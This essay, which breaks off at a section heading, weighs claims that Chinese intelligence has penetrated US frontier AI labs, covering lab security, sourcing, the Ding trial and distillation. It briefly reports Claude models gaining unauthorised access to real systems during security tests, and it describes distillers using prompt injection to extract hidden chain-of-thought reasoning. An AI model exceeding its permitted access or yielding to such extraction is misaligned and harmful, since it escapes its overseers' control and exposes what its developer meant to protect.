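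Anthropic writes that it can't commit to these recommendations "unilaterally and unconditionally". It aims to stay in line with them if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. On its own, it plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, extend them to more kinds of misuse, monitor its internal work closely, and fund research into defences against the world's best-resourced attackers.

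This is close to the 2024 assessment's argument about competition. Like Gladstone, Anthropic thinks outside bodies should judge whether every developer's case for safety is good enough, probably through regulation eventually. The company has therefore accepted much of Gladstone's diagnosis, though without saying whether China has already broken in.

Even the industry recommendation would fall short of what Gladstone wants, because Harris and Harris say superintelligence would almost certainly need SL5. Anthropic says the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible system of regulation, so it might ask for more than SL4 if it thought China was making that kind of effort.

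### Deadlines and isolated networks

Anthropic publishes its more concrete goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, where it says it hopes and expects its models to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal the weights. It then says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", and neither statement is a promise to stop Chinese intelligence.

The roadmap, last updated on 19 October 2026, does include work that such a promise would need. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by human and AI insiders. That might catch some of the people the ASL-3 standard left out. By 1 July 2027, it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of security improvements. The list now includes the physical security of data centres because the company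 is building more of its own.

Anthropic thinks it plausible that by early 2027 its systems could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, the threshold at which it recommends SL4 to the industry. On that schedule, the models that most need protection could arrive months before the deadline for the main security project. The company says it hopes to finish its goals on time or early. In 2025, an expert told Gladstone that models needing SL4 might arrive before anyone could build that level of security.

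Anthropic has also been testing the measure at the centre of SL5, a fully isolated network. In May 2026 it said that after its first discussions it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". By October it had built a prototype of its key workflows under extreme security and had run real work on it, mainly to measure how much productivity it would lose. It said it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. It hadn't concentrated on equally strong physical security, though, and Harris and Harris thought data centres were easiest to attack physically.

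### Moving 150 engineers

On 31 August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. The move was part of a push that began in early April, months before the incidents that prompted the announcement, although Fortune (2026) reported it as one of several responses by AI companies to misbehaving models. In three of those incidents, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after someone left an internet connection open in a test environment run by an outside company.

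In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it made the April push because it had determined that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". Its Mythos model had become good enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company was also using far more AI agents internally and adding new infrastructure quickly.

An Anthropic executive very plainly made Gladstone's case that the labs are exposed to espionage. But the company was describing its own situation in the spring of 2026, so the admission doesn't prove that Gladstone was right about every lab a year earlier. Anthropic also doesn't say that it found a spy or a stolen model.

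Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic unless someone had approved it. These measures make it harder to reach the weights and to get them out unnoticed, the two steps in the former researcher's story about OpenAI. An intelligence service could still recruit someone with permission to access the weights and send data out.

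Anthropic paused most new product features during the security push, moved some researchers to security work, and let teams return to their old jobs only when they had met strict criteria. Most had done so by early summer. The pause is evidence against the claim that a frontier lab will never slow down for security. The only evidence of how well the work turned out is the company's own account, because it publishes neither the criteria nor an independent test of the result.

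OpenAI's newer measures, as Fortune describes them, are aimed at its own models. It has added tools meant to alert its safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model. If staff can't resolve the alert in that time, the tools trigger an automatic pause. They might help if a spy hijacked one of OpenAI's agents, but they wouldn't detect an engineer explaining a training method to a friend. Neither OpenAI, in its April 2025 statement, nor Google DeepMind, in its June 2024 statement, claimed it could keep out a state.

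### The State Department and the White House

In June 2024, the State Department distanced itself from the assessment it had paid for. It repeated the disclaimer on the report's title page to The Washington Times and called Gladstone's work "just one of many sources" that it and other agencies might consult in assessing the risks of AI. It also noted that people in the field disagree about how serious and urgent those risks are.

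A department would normally say this about a contractor's report, whether or not its officials were impressed. They neither said that Gladstone had misjudged the labs nor confirmed any of its findings. The mention of disagreement is a mild caution, but it refers to the risks of AI in general. Someone could doubt that AI will soon become uncontrollable and still agree that the labs are easy to steal from.

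The department didn't respond when TIME asked in March 2024 whether its nonproliferation bureau had decided to add AI to the risks it monitors. The answer would have shown whether the officials who commissioned the work had found it persuasive enough to act on.

The White House did not respond to Perrigo's request for comment in April 2025. Officials may have thought the report was weak, taken it so seriously that they didn't want to discuss it, or not read it. Governments also tend not to say whether a foreign intelligence service has penetrated an American company, because either answer could reveal to that service what the government knows.

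On 1 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order came more than thirteen months after the 2025 report, so its timing is poor evidence that Gladstone's accusations prompted it. OpenAI published its own proposal for federal rules the day after the order. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes Washington as searching for a federal approach at the time.

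## Whether the evidence supports the claim of penetration

Since neither the labs nor the government settled whether Chinese intelligence was inside the frontier labs, we have to judge the claim by the evidence that Harris and Harris collected and by how they reasoned from it. They never lay their argument out in steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. China wants the labs' secrets.
2. China has intelligence services capable of stealing them.
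3. The labs are poorly defended.
4. People inside the labs believe that theft has already happened.
5. Therefore China has penetrated the labs.

Named sources support the first three premises, but the fourth comes mainly from Gladstone's anonymous sources. Even if all four are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without some idea of how often China tries to penetrate the labs and how often it succeeds.

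### From motive to penetration

A White House memorandum of April 2026 is good evidence that China wants American AI, but poor evidence that anyone has broken into a lab. In it Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign entities of running large campaigns to extract American models, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes these entities as "cracking into" American networks, but it also reports Kratsios as saying that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals. That fits distillation much better than penetration, because a thief who had taken the weights would have the original model.

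Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly called Chinese industrial espionage a primary concern for leading labs, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks.

The capability of China's intelligence services is also well documented. In a study for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Tromblay (2025) describes a system that combines hacking, technology transfer disguised as collaboration, and insiders, whom he considers the most damaging. Harris and Harris cite a press report that China's state-backed hacking programme is larger than those of all other major nations combined, and that it has broken into major American broadband companies. Those companies had security teams, so a frontier lab can't assume that its own will keep state hackers out.

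The testimony about weak defences is more mixed, but much of it is public. Helen Toner leads the Georgetown centre where Andrew Lohn works, and she sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that American AI companies are vulnerable to cyber intrusions and insider threats, and that thieves had already taken trade secrets from top firms. Anthropic has also said that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Most details about weaknesses inside particular labs, such as the two flaws at OpenAI, still come from anonymous former staff.

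Greg Allen, whom Perrigo quotes as an independent expert, also supports this premise by comparing China's services with the weaker gangs that hacked Nvidia. His argument is sound if the labs are no better protected than Nvidia was, which seems likely for companies that were start-ups a few years earlier. But we can infer from it only what would probably happen if China made a serious attempt.

| Step | Public support | What depends on anonymous judgment |
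|---|---|---|
| China wants the secrets | Strong, though much of it concerns distillation by companies | Very little |
| China has capable services | Strong, from operations against other industries | Secret techniques for attacking data centres |
| The labs are poorly defended | Fair, from RAND, Toner, Allen and Anthropic | The specific flaws at OpenAI |
| Insiders believe theft has happened | Little outside Gladstone's accounts | Nearly all of it |
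| China has penetrated every lab | None that covers every lab | One former defence official's assessment and the authors' inference |

The last step depends heavily on facts that nobody has published, as a hypothetical example shows. If China makes ten serious, independent attempts on a lab, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%. That falls to about 40% if each attempt has only a 5% chance, and to 36% if China makes two attempts at 20% each. Jeremie Harris's claim that there is "no way in hell" the labs are clean would be reasonable in the first case but reckless in the other two. Allen's argument is a reason to assume a higher chance per attempt, but it doesn't establish the number of attempts.

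The word "all" makes the claim even harder to support. Suppose there are three frontier labs and we are 95% sure that each has been penetrated. If the cases are independent, we should be only about 86% sure that all three have been. The cases are linked, though, because one corrupted software library could compromise every lab at once. But Harris and Harris describe no single operation that reached them all.

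### How the claim hardened

In February 2024, Harris and colleagues wrote that the most advanced AI systems "could be stolen". Their full plan added that, without government help for the labs, attempts at theft would probably succeed, "if they have not already". They based this on their own earlier survey and the private opinions of lab staff.

By June, Edouard Harris was telling The Washington Times that American work was "being stolen on a routine basis". In that interview, the brothers told two new stories, one about laptops in coffee shops and one about a security official who drew the wrong conclusion from Chinese leaderboards. Both stories describe carelessness but not theft, so the claim had become much stronger without published evidence to support it.

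In April 2025 Harris and Harris wrote that lab insiders had told them, during the investigation of 2022 to early 2024, that nation-states regularly stole model weights. If so, they had already heard this when they wrote "could be stolen". Perhaps they were being careful in a document written for a government department, or their sources hadn't yet agreed to let them use it. They may also have heard loose remarks at the time and later treated them as stronger evidence. We can't tell which from what they published.

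The 2025 claim is also about penetration, which is different from regular theft. A thief can hack a server once without keeping any presence in the lab, so evidence of regular theft would support the claim without establishing it. The former defence official was the only new witness who used nearly the words "almost certainly" penetrated. The report's other new evidence was the OpenAI flaws, the account of leaked Google research and the opinions of other interviewees.

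In a footnote, Harris and Harris say that the insiders' concerns "were justified". They also list public incidents, including a phishing campaign against OpenAI staff, a Google engineer charged with stealing trade secrets, and a cryptographic key that Chinese hackers obtained from Microsoft. These cases justify concern, but a phishing email is only an attempt, and the Microsoft key gave access to data in the company's cloud, which is quite different from access to a research lab's training methods. In another footnote, Harris and Harris say that other countries have probably penetrated the labs as well, but they don't name the countries or give a reason.

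By the brothers' own account, security at the labs improved somewhat over those fourteen months. That doesn't refute the claim, since an intruder who got in when security was worse might still be there. But worsening defences can't explain why the brothers became more confident. Either they learned something in that time that they haven't published, or they became surer of what they already thought.

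### The interview method

Harris and Harris appear to have found many of their witnesses through people they already knew. They describe four years of work with a network of insiders at the labs and the national security agencies. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that conversations with friends at the frontier labs, including OpenAI, had shaped the brothers' views before they briefed officials. This is a normal way to get people to talk about a sensitive subject, but it means that the witnesses may know one another and have heard the same stories, and that people who thought their lab's security was fine were less likely to be included.

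The same is true of the former special forces and intelligence operators. Jeremie Harris said on The Cognitive Revolution that the relevant specialists are an "extremely small community" whose members are closely networked and trust each other a lot. He meant this as a reason to value their knowledge, and it is one, but people in such a community also tend to pick up each other's opinions.

The 2025 report has no section on method. Its section called "Scope of the investigation" is about how the government might work with the labs. Harris and Harris don't publish the questions they asked, how many people they asked about penetration, or how many disagreed. We don't know whether they asked each witness how he knew what he claimed.

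The report describes its sources better on another subject, whether people will lose control of superintelligent AI. According to a footnote, that assessment draws on discussions with 12 current or former lab researchers. The authors compared researchers who had a financial interest in a lab with those who didn't and found no noticeable difference. The sample is small, but readers know its size and that the authors checked one possible source of bias. The report could have included the same information about espionage without naming anyone.

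Several of the most important stories have a single source, and details shift when the brothers retell them. In the written report, a cheap attack could disable a $2 billion data centre. On the podcast, the brothers described what seems to be the same site as a $10 billion facility. ASPEED, the Taiwanese maker of server management chips, has 70% of the market in the report and about 80% on the podcast. People often get figures wrong in conversation, and neither mistake is about penetration. But nobody outside Gladstone has the notes or recordings needed to check the other stories.

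Redaction is a smaller problem for this claim than it first appears. The authors blacked out a great deal about sabotage, supply chains and side channels, often for the good reason that the weaknesses still exist, but the paragraph with the former defence official's assessment has no redactions. If he gave them a case to support it, they didn't hide it there. A long blacked-out passage in the introduction, just after the story of Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI, might contain more.

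The method drew criticism as early as the 2024 plan. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, declined to comment on it to VentureBeat but pointed to a social media post that summed up his view. The reporter took the post as a complaint that the survey was unscientific, and one reply to it said a Twitter poll would give more representative data.

The complaint that Gladstone's sample was unrepresentative only partly applies to espionage. Gladstone needed a representative sample to show what AI workers in general believe, and it didn't have one. But one witness with direct knowledge is better evidence of whether a spy is inside a lab than a thousand people chosen at random.

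Other named critics addressed different claims. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt objected to Edouard Harris's interest in extreme scenarios of AI catastrophe, and William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, objected to the idea that open-source AI threatens humanity. The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* criticizes the USCC, calling the evidence behind its Manhattan Project proposal "threadbare". Nathan Labenz, who interviewed the brothers for The Cognitive Revolution, accepted much of what they said about weak security. But he thought securing a national project would damage American values so much that the country should try to rebuild trust with China instead.

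Gladstone has a reasonable defence of its interviews. Espionage is secret, so Gladstone could not be expected to interview the spies themselves. Lab staff and former operators are probably the best witnesses a private firm can reach, and Gladstone has no power to search a company's servers or demand its records. Its sources also had good reasons to stay anonymous. Toner says existing law, which focuses on illegal activity, leaves AI whistleblowers largely unprotected. The government might not have found the spies either. According to Defense One, the White House has told national security agencies to help protect American AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it like the one for quantum technology.

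This defence supports the claim of exposure better than the claim of penetration. A former special forces operator who walks round a building can say how he would attack it, and a lab engineer can say which servers he could reach. Neither would normally know whether a colleague reports to Beijing. The best witness would be someone who had worked on a counterintelligence case at a lab. The former defence official may have done so, but Harris and Harris say only that he had extensive counterintelligence experience.

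Independent auditors could check the evidence without making everything public. Toner suggests having auditors work in a company's offices under a confidentiality agreement, to give outsiders a view of how companies develop and test AI. These auditors could also look for the Slack messages about OpenAI's flaws, search old access logs, and compare the results with the former researcher's story. They might still miss a well-hidden spy, but they could tell us whether Gladstone's most detailed witness was right, which would be a reason to trust or distrust the others.

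### Five witnesses or one rumour

Connections between witnesses matter because independent accounts quickly strengthen a claim, while witnesses who repeat the same account add no further evidence.

Suppose we start with even odds that a lab is penetrated, or 1 to 1. A witness then says that it is. If he is three times as likely to say so when the lab is penetrated as when it isn't, his testimony triples the odds, to 3 to 1. Now suppose that five witnesses say it, and each has his own source of knowledge. The odds triple five times:

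3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

We should then put the odds that the claim of penetration is true at 243 to 1, a probability of more than 99%. If all five sources are repeating one rumour, the last four add no evidence, and the odds stay at 3 to 1, or 75%.

The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. Someone who starts at 10 to 1 against penetration ends up at about 24 to 1 in favour if the five witnesses are independent, but at 10 to 3 against, a probability of 23%, if all five are repeating one rumour. So two reasonable people could hear the same five interviews and reach opposite conclusions, depending on whether they thought the witnesses had been talking to each other.

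Gladstone's published evidence doesn't include five witnesses of this quality. One person says outright that all the labs are penetrated. The former OpenAI researcher and the one who joked about "the leading Chinese AI lab" were both probably guessing. They might have guessed the same thing at labs with no spies, so their opinions should barely change the odds. The insiders who spoke of regular theft of weights could change them much more, if any of them had seen the evidence himself. Harris and Harris had "dozens of sources" on poor security, but people can agree that security is poor without any of them having seen a spy.

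### The authors' interests

A consultancy as small as Gladstone has much to gain from another contract like the State Department's. In the 2025 report, Harris and Harris repeatedly offer to share more in person, including ways to deal with staff who fail vetting and "extensive further recommendations" on server chips. There are security reasons not to publish such details, but the offers are also a good way for Gladstone to find clients.

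Jeremie Harris said in 2024 that Gladstone had taken no outside funding, which counters the suspicion that an AI company or an advocacy group had paid for that year's conclusions. But the firm still had its own interest in government work.

Mark Beall, who co-wrote the 2024 assessment, had a more openly political interest. In January 2024, while he was still Gladstone's chief executive, he wrote on X that safeguards were urgently needed "before we get an AI 9/11". He and the brothers finished the assessment the following month. Americans for AI Safety, the Super PAC he co-founded with Republican consultant Brendan Steinhauser, launched in March. According to VentureBeat, it already had initial funding and planned to raise millions for a national campaign to educate voters. Beall praised the assessment, then said that "now, the real work begins" and that Congress needed to pass a first law.

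Beall's biographies fit this pattern. Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Mark Beall* calls him a "defense technology and public sector sales leader", so selling to government was part of his profession. In his later job, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mark Beall, Jr*, he directs the AI Policy Network's dealings with Congress and the executive branch. Campaigning against a danger one believes in is not improper, but readers of the 2024 assessment should know that one of its authors had taken a public position before he and his colleagues delivered it.

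Beall didn't write the 2025 report, so his campaigning has little bearing on the claim that every lab is penetrated. The brothers' commercial interest does bear on it. But they printed several remarks that weaken their own case, such as the OpenAI researcher's admission that he was guessing, and Perrigo notes that they neither support nor oppose a national superintelligence project. The labs also have a strong commercial interest in appearing secure. These interests matter most when a claim rests only on somebody's judgment, because we then have to rely on that person's neutrality. They matter much less for the OpenAI flaws, because whether those existed is a matter of fact.

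### What a missing Chinese model shows

Another illustrative example shows how little the security official in the Harris brothers' story could conclude from the absence of an equal Chinese model.

The absence of an equal Chinese model should give a lab's head of security little comfort, because an intelligence service may keep a stolen model to itself. Suppose China has stolen the lab's work in 100 of 200 possible worlds, so our belief in theft starts at 50%. Suppose also that no equal Chinese model appears in 80 of the 100 worlds with theft and in 95 of the 100 without it. If we see no such model, 175 possible worlds remain, and China has stolen the work in 80 of them. Our belief in theft falls only from 50% to about 46%.

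The answer would be different if the thief wanted customers. Suppose a Chinese company would release an equal model after most thefts, so that only 30 of the 100 worlds with theft had no such model. Seeing no such model would then lower our belief that a theft occurred to 24%.

An equal model can mislead people in the opposite direction. On the first set of numbers, one appears in 20 of the worlds with theft and 5 of those without, so seeing it would raise our belief in theft to 80%. But this figure depends heavily on how rarely Chinese engineers could build such a model without theft. If they managed it in 15 of the worlds without theft, seeing the model would raise our belief only to about 57%. There are good reasons to think they are capable. The USCC commissioner Mike Kuiken told The Washington Times (2025) that export controls push Chinese engineers to look for new solutions. Toner calls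 them "genuinely innovative" and warns against basing policy on the assumption that China's progress comes only from theft.

### Whether the United States has a lead

Edouard Harris said in June 2024 that the United States had "no margin" and "no leadership" in AI. In 2025 Harris and Harris wrote that until the labs are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose." For the models people can use, this is wrong by every available estimate, although the estimates vary.

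Around the time of the 2025 report, Fist testified to the House Science Committee that DeepSeek's best work was about eight months behind the state of the art. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence firm, thought in May of that year that Chinese models were probably three to six months behind, based on public ratings from head-to-head comparisons. The most recent estimate comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that covers AI risk. Almost two years after DeepSeek's breakthrough, it found that China's best models scored about as well across dozens of tests as American models had six and a half months earlier. It also quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who put the American lead at six to nine months.

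These figures are averages over public tests, so the gap may be smaller in some skills and larger in others. They also leave out models that either country keeps secret, such as a stolen copy of an American model run by a Chinese agency. We can therefore conclude from the lag that Chinese companies haven't caught up in public, but not whether anyone has broken into a lab. A few months is also a small margin if the technology matters as much as Gladstone thinks.

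Supporters of the theft claim can attribute the lag to China's shortage of chips. Harris and Harris cite DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that American export controls on AI hardware were the main limit on Chinese progress. How well the shortage explains the lag depends on what China is supposed to have stolen. If China copied a model's weights, it wouldn't have to train the model, so a lack of training chips can't explain why it has nothing as good, though a shortage could explain why it can't offer the model to millions of users. If China stole training methods, it would still need the chips to train with, and would remain behind even if it knew every secret the American labs had.

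According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and researchers would expect that gap alone to put China about 13 months behind. That is plausible, because at the fifteenfold yearly growth in RAND's figures, a sixteenfold shortage amounts to slightly more than a year. By this rough check, the shortage of chips more than explains China's lag, but it leaves unexplained why the lag is only half as long as expected.

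Theft of methods could be part of the answer, but the figures can be explained without it. 80,000 Hours also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which would be like giving China four times as many chips. Halving the 13 months gives the observed six and a half, with nothing left for spying to explain. The figures fit so neatly that they may come from the same calculation, and they also leave out Chinese ingenuity, which must have contributed something. Toner says that public information doesn't show how much distillation helps, and doubts that it is the main factor, so stolen methods may still have contributed.

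A shortage of chips can explain how China could have stolen the labs' methods and still be behind. But if that is the explanation, America's better supply of chips is a lead that stealing more methods won't remove, which contradicts the claim that America has no lead. Kratsios's point about distillation also weakens that claim, because a developer stays ahead if copies of its model can't match the original.

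Near the end of the 2025 report, Harris and Harris explain that they mean only the danger of theft and sabotage at the very end of the race. On this reading, the lead is real now but would disappear when it mattered most. A six-month lag doesn't contradict that, since China would need to succeed only once, at the right moment. But this claim is a prediction about what China could do later. It would be true if the labs are vulnerable and stay that way, even if no Chinese agent has yet got inside any of them.

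## What the public record of theft shows

Evidence about spying on the labs comes from public accounts as well as anonymous interviews. Since 2023, prosecutors, intelligence agencies and the companies themselves have described several thefts and attempted thefts. The cases differ in what was taken, and even more in how much anyone has established about who the thief was working for.

| Case | What was taken | By whom | For whom | How well proven |
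|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff forum, early 2023 | Details of its technology | A hacker | Nobody else, OpenAI believed | OpenAI told its staff; the hacker's identity isn't public |
| Microsoft's signing key, 2023 | A key that opened customers' email | Hackers based in China | The Chinese state, according to US officials | Well established, but no frontier lab was the target |
| Phishing of OpenAI staff, 2024 | Nothing, as far as OpenAI reported | A group called SweetSpecter | Not established | OpenAI's own account |
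| Google's data-centre technology, 2022–23 | More than 2,000 pages | Linwei Ding, an engineer | His own business plans in China | Theft proven to a jury, now under appeal; the espionage counts failed |
| Trade secrets of Google and other companies | Confidential data, some of it sent to Iran | Three engineers, allegedly | Not established | Charges |
| Distillation, since late 2024 | Billions of tokens of model output | Six Chinese companies | Themselves, probably with Beijing's knowledge | Assessment by three US agencies, complaints by the labs |
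| OpenAI's conference room, 2026 | Recordings of meetings, allegedly | Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer | Not established | Charges; he pleaded not guilty |

### The break-ins Gladstone cited

Harris and Harris pointed to the first three cases as signs that lab insiders were right to worry. In the earliest, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and copied details of the company's technology. He didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the break-in in July 2024.

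OpenAI's executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Even if they were right, the breach is still concerning, because security at SL1 or SL2 on RAND's scale should stop such a hacker. The case also shows that a leading lab could lose technical information and keep the loss from the public for more than a year.

In October 2024 OpenAI reported that SweetSpecter, a group it suspected was based in China, had sent phishing emails to its employees. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached malware. OpenAI said its filters had blocked the emails sent to work addresses. So someone in China probably wanted access to OpenAI's computers, but this method failed.

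The Microsoft hackers were much more successful. They obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login credentials, forged credentials with it, and read American officials' email. The State Department, one of the victims, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The case is good evidence for the labs of what Chinese hackers can do to a company with a large security staff, and of how easily such a company can miss it.

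### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The best-proven theft from a company that owns a frontier lab required no hacking. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, had legitimate access to what he took. Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024 with four counts of theft of trade secrets, then expanded the case in February 2025 to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage.

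*Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a US Department of Justice press release about the verdict, summarises the evidence against Ding. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics processors, a network card that passes data between machines at high speed, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

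Ding took the designs of the machinery that trains and runs Google's models. The charges don't mention model weights. The files could still have been very useful to a Chinese company, since running a huge cluster efficiently gets more out of a limited supply of chips. The chip designs were probably harder to use, because a company would also need a factory able to make the chips. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that some of the blueprints were meant to reduce Google's reliance on Nvidia. China also wants to rely less on Nvidia.

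He pursued business in China while he was copying Google's files. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. A Zhisuan document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* described the company's experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The Justice Department describes his pitch to investors but does not describe a working machine.

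Ding's case is strong evidence that Google was vulnerable to insiders in 2022 and 2023. He uploaded files for about a year. According to prosecutors, while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern use his Google identification card several times so that he would appear to be at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. SL3 is supposed to protect against a single employee with access, and Google has had far longer to learn about espionage than OpenAI or Anthropic.

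The Ding case is much weaker evidence of Chinese state espionage. On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts, after three hours of deliberation according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). To convict him of economic espionage, the jurors had to find that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. They had heard that he planned to help two entities controlled by that government with an AI supercomputer and custom chips. They had also heard that he applied to a "talent plan", a government programme that encourages skilled people to work in China, and wrote in his application that he would help the country get computing infrastructure "on par with the international level".

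An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria, who had presided over the trial, threw out all seven espionage counts but let the seven theft counts stand. He ruled that no rational jury could have concluded beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that the Chinese government would benefit.

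The dates seem to have mattered a great deal. Ding applied to the talent plan in late 2023, and the Zhisuan document dates from that November, months after the last of the uploads covered by the charges. He may have been thinking only of his own company when he copied the files, and decided to seek state support later. The ruling shows only that prosecutors hadn't proved the state of mind the law requires, which leaves open whether Beijing had a part in the theft. But nothing in the published evidence describes a Chinese intelligence officer recruiting Ding, paying him or telling him what to take.

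On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of twelve months in prison. The sentencing guidelines range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too little for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, Ding also received two years of supervised release and had to pay more than $189,000.

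MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department later sanctioned Ding's business network, and also notes his appeal. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the October sanctions covered five Chinese entities. The government can impose sanctions without a jury verdict, so they don't restore what the judge had thrown out. The State Department treated the companies around Ding as beneficiaries of a theft, which fits the commercial explanation at least as well as the espionage one.

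Other Google insiders may have stolen for other reasons. In the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, prosecutors announced charges against three San Jose engineers accused of conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies, and of moving confidential data to unauthorised places, including Iran. The indictment is only an accusation, and moving data to Iran would not by itself show that the data went to the Iranian government.

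### Learning from a model's answers

American officials and companies have complained most about distillation. In a distillation campaign, a company sends a stronger model a great many questions, perhaps chosen to cover a skill such as programming, and trains its own weaker model on the answers. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) calls these campaigns model extraction attacks and describes them as a cheap way to improve a weaker model.

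The weaker model learns little from wrong or shallow answers, so the company also wants the reasoning behind each answer. Many advanced models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they reply, and their developers often hide it from customers. A distiller can try to extract it with prompt injection, instructions written to make the model reveal what its developer meant to hide.

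OpenAI and Anthropic complained about this in early 2026. Axios reported that they accused Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In February Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. The campaigns would be easier to spot from what many accounts had in common than from how much any one account was used.

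On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency backed the accusation in a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, across millions of interactions since at least late 2024.

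Those quantities are consistent with Anthropic's. Its 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens if each produced a thousand, which is only a guess at a typical length. However, the agencies may not have reached their total independently. The records of these exchanges are stored on the American companies' servers, so the agencies may have relied partly on the same logs.

According to the agencies' account, as reported by ExecutiveGov, the companies spread their requests over the labs' own interfaces, cloud platforms and third-party resellers. To get round the labs' ban on customers in China, they used a grey market of proxy services known as "transfer stations", and they bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers. The agencies concluded that distillation was a core part of several companies' development strategy, and that it had narrowed the gap with American models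 while cutting the cost of research and computing.

That gives distillation a more central role in Chinese progress than either Toner or Chan does. Chan told the Select Committee it was one more way to make progress. The agencies can see secret intelligence that Toner and Chan can't. But a company can rely heavily on distillation and still owe most of its progress to its own engineers, because its gains depend on how it uses the answers. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the agencies also acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique in AI research. They object to companies extracting restricted capabilities from someone else's model to train their own.

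The advisory is more cautious about Beijing. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the activity. The article does not report that the government directed it, and many governments know what their companies do abroad without intervening.

Besides needing no break-in, distillation gives the copier less than stolen weights would:

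- The copier gets answers to the questions he asked, and may miss abilities he didn't think to test. A thief with the weights has everything the model can do.
- He still has to train a model of his own, with his own chips.
- The lab can close his accounts, though it can't recall the answers he already has.

Kratsios also warned in April that distillation can strip out protections built into the original model, as a thief with the weights can.

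The size of the distillation campaigns may be slight evidence that Chinese companies don't already have the weights of the best American models. A company with its own copy of Claude could query it privately instead of buying thousands of accounts through middlemen. But it might still buy the accounts, because running a copy takes scarce chips, while distillation uses the American lab's computers. An intelligence service that had stolen a model also might not share it with DeepSeek or anyone else. The size of the campaigns is almost no evidence either way about theft by spy agencies or theft of training methods.

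China rejects the accusations. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the White House's claims in April "pure slander". When the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike later described Chinese hacking of technology firms, an embassy spokesperson said that Beijing opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law, and accused the company of smearing China. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială, noul front al spionajului*, which relays Reuters, adds that he called for the two countries to cooperate on AI instead. Most governments would issue general denials like these whether or not the accusations were true, and the denials don't address what any particular company did with an American model.

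### A recorder behind the television

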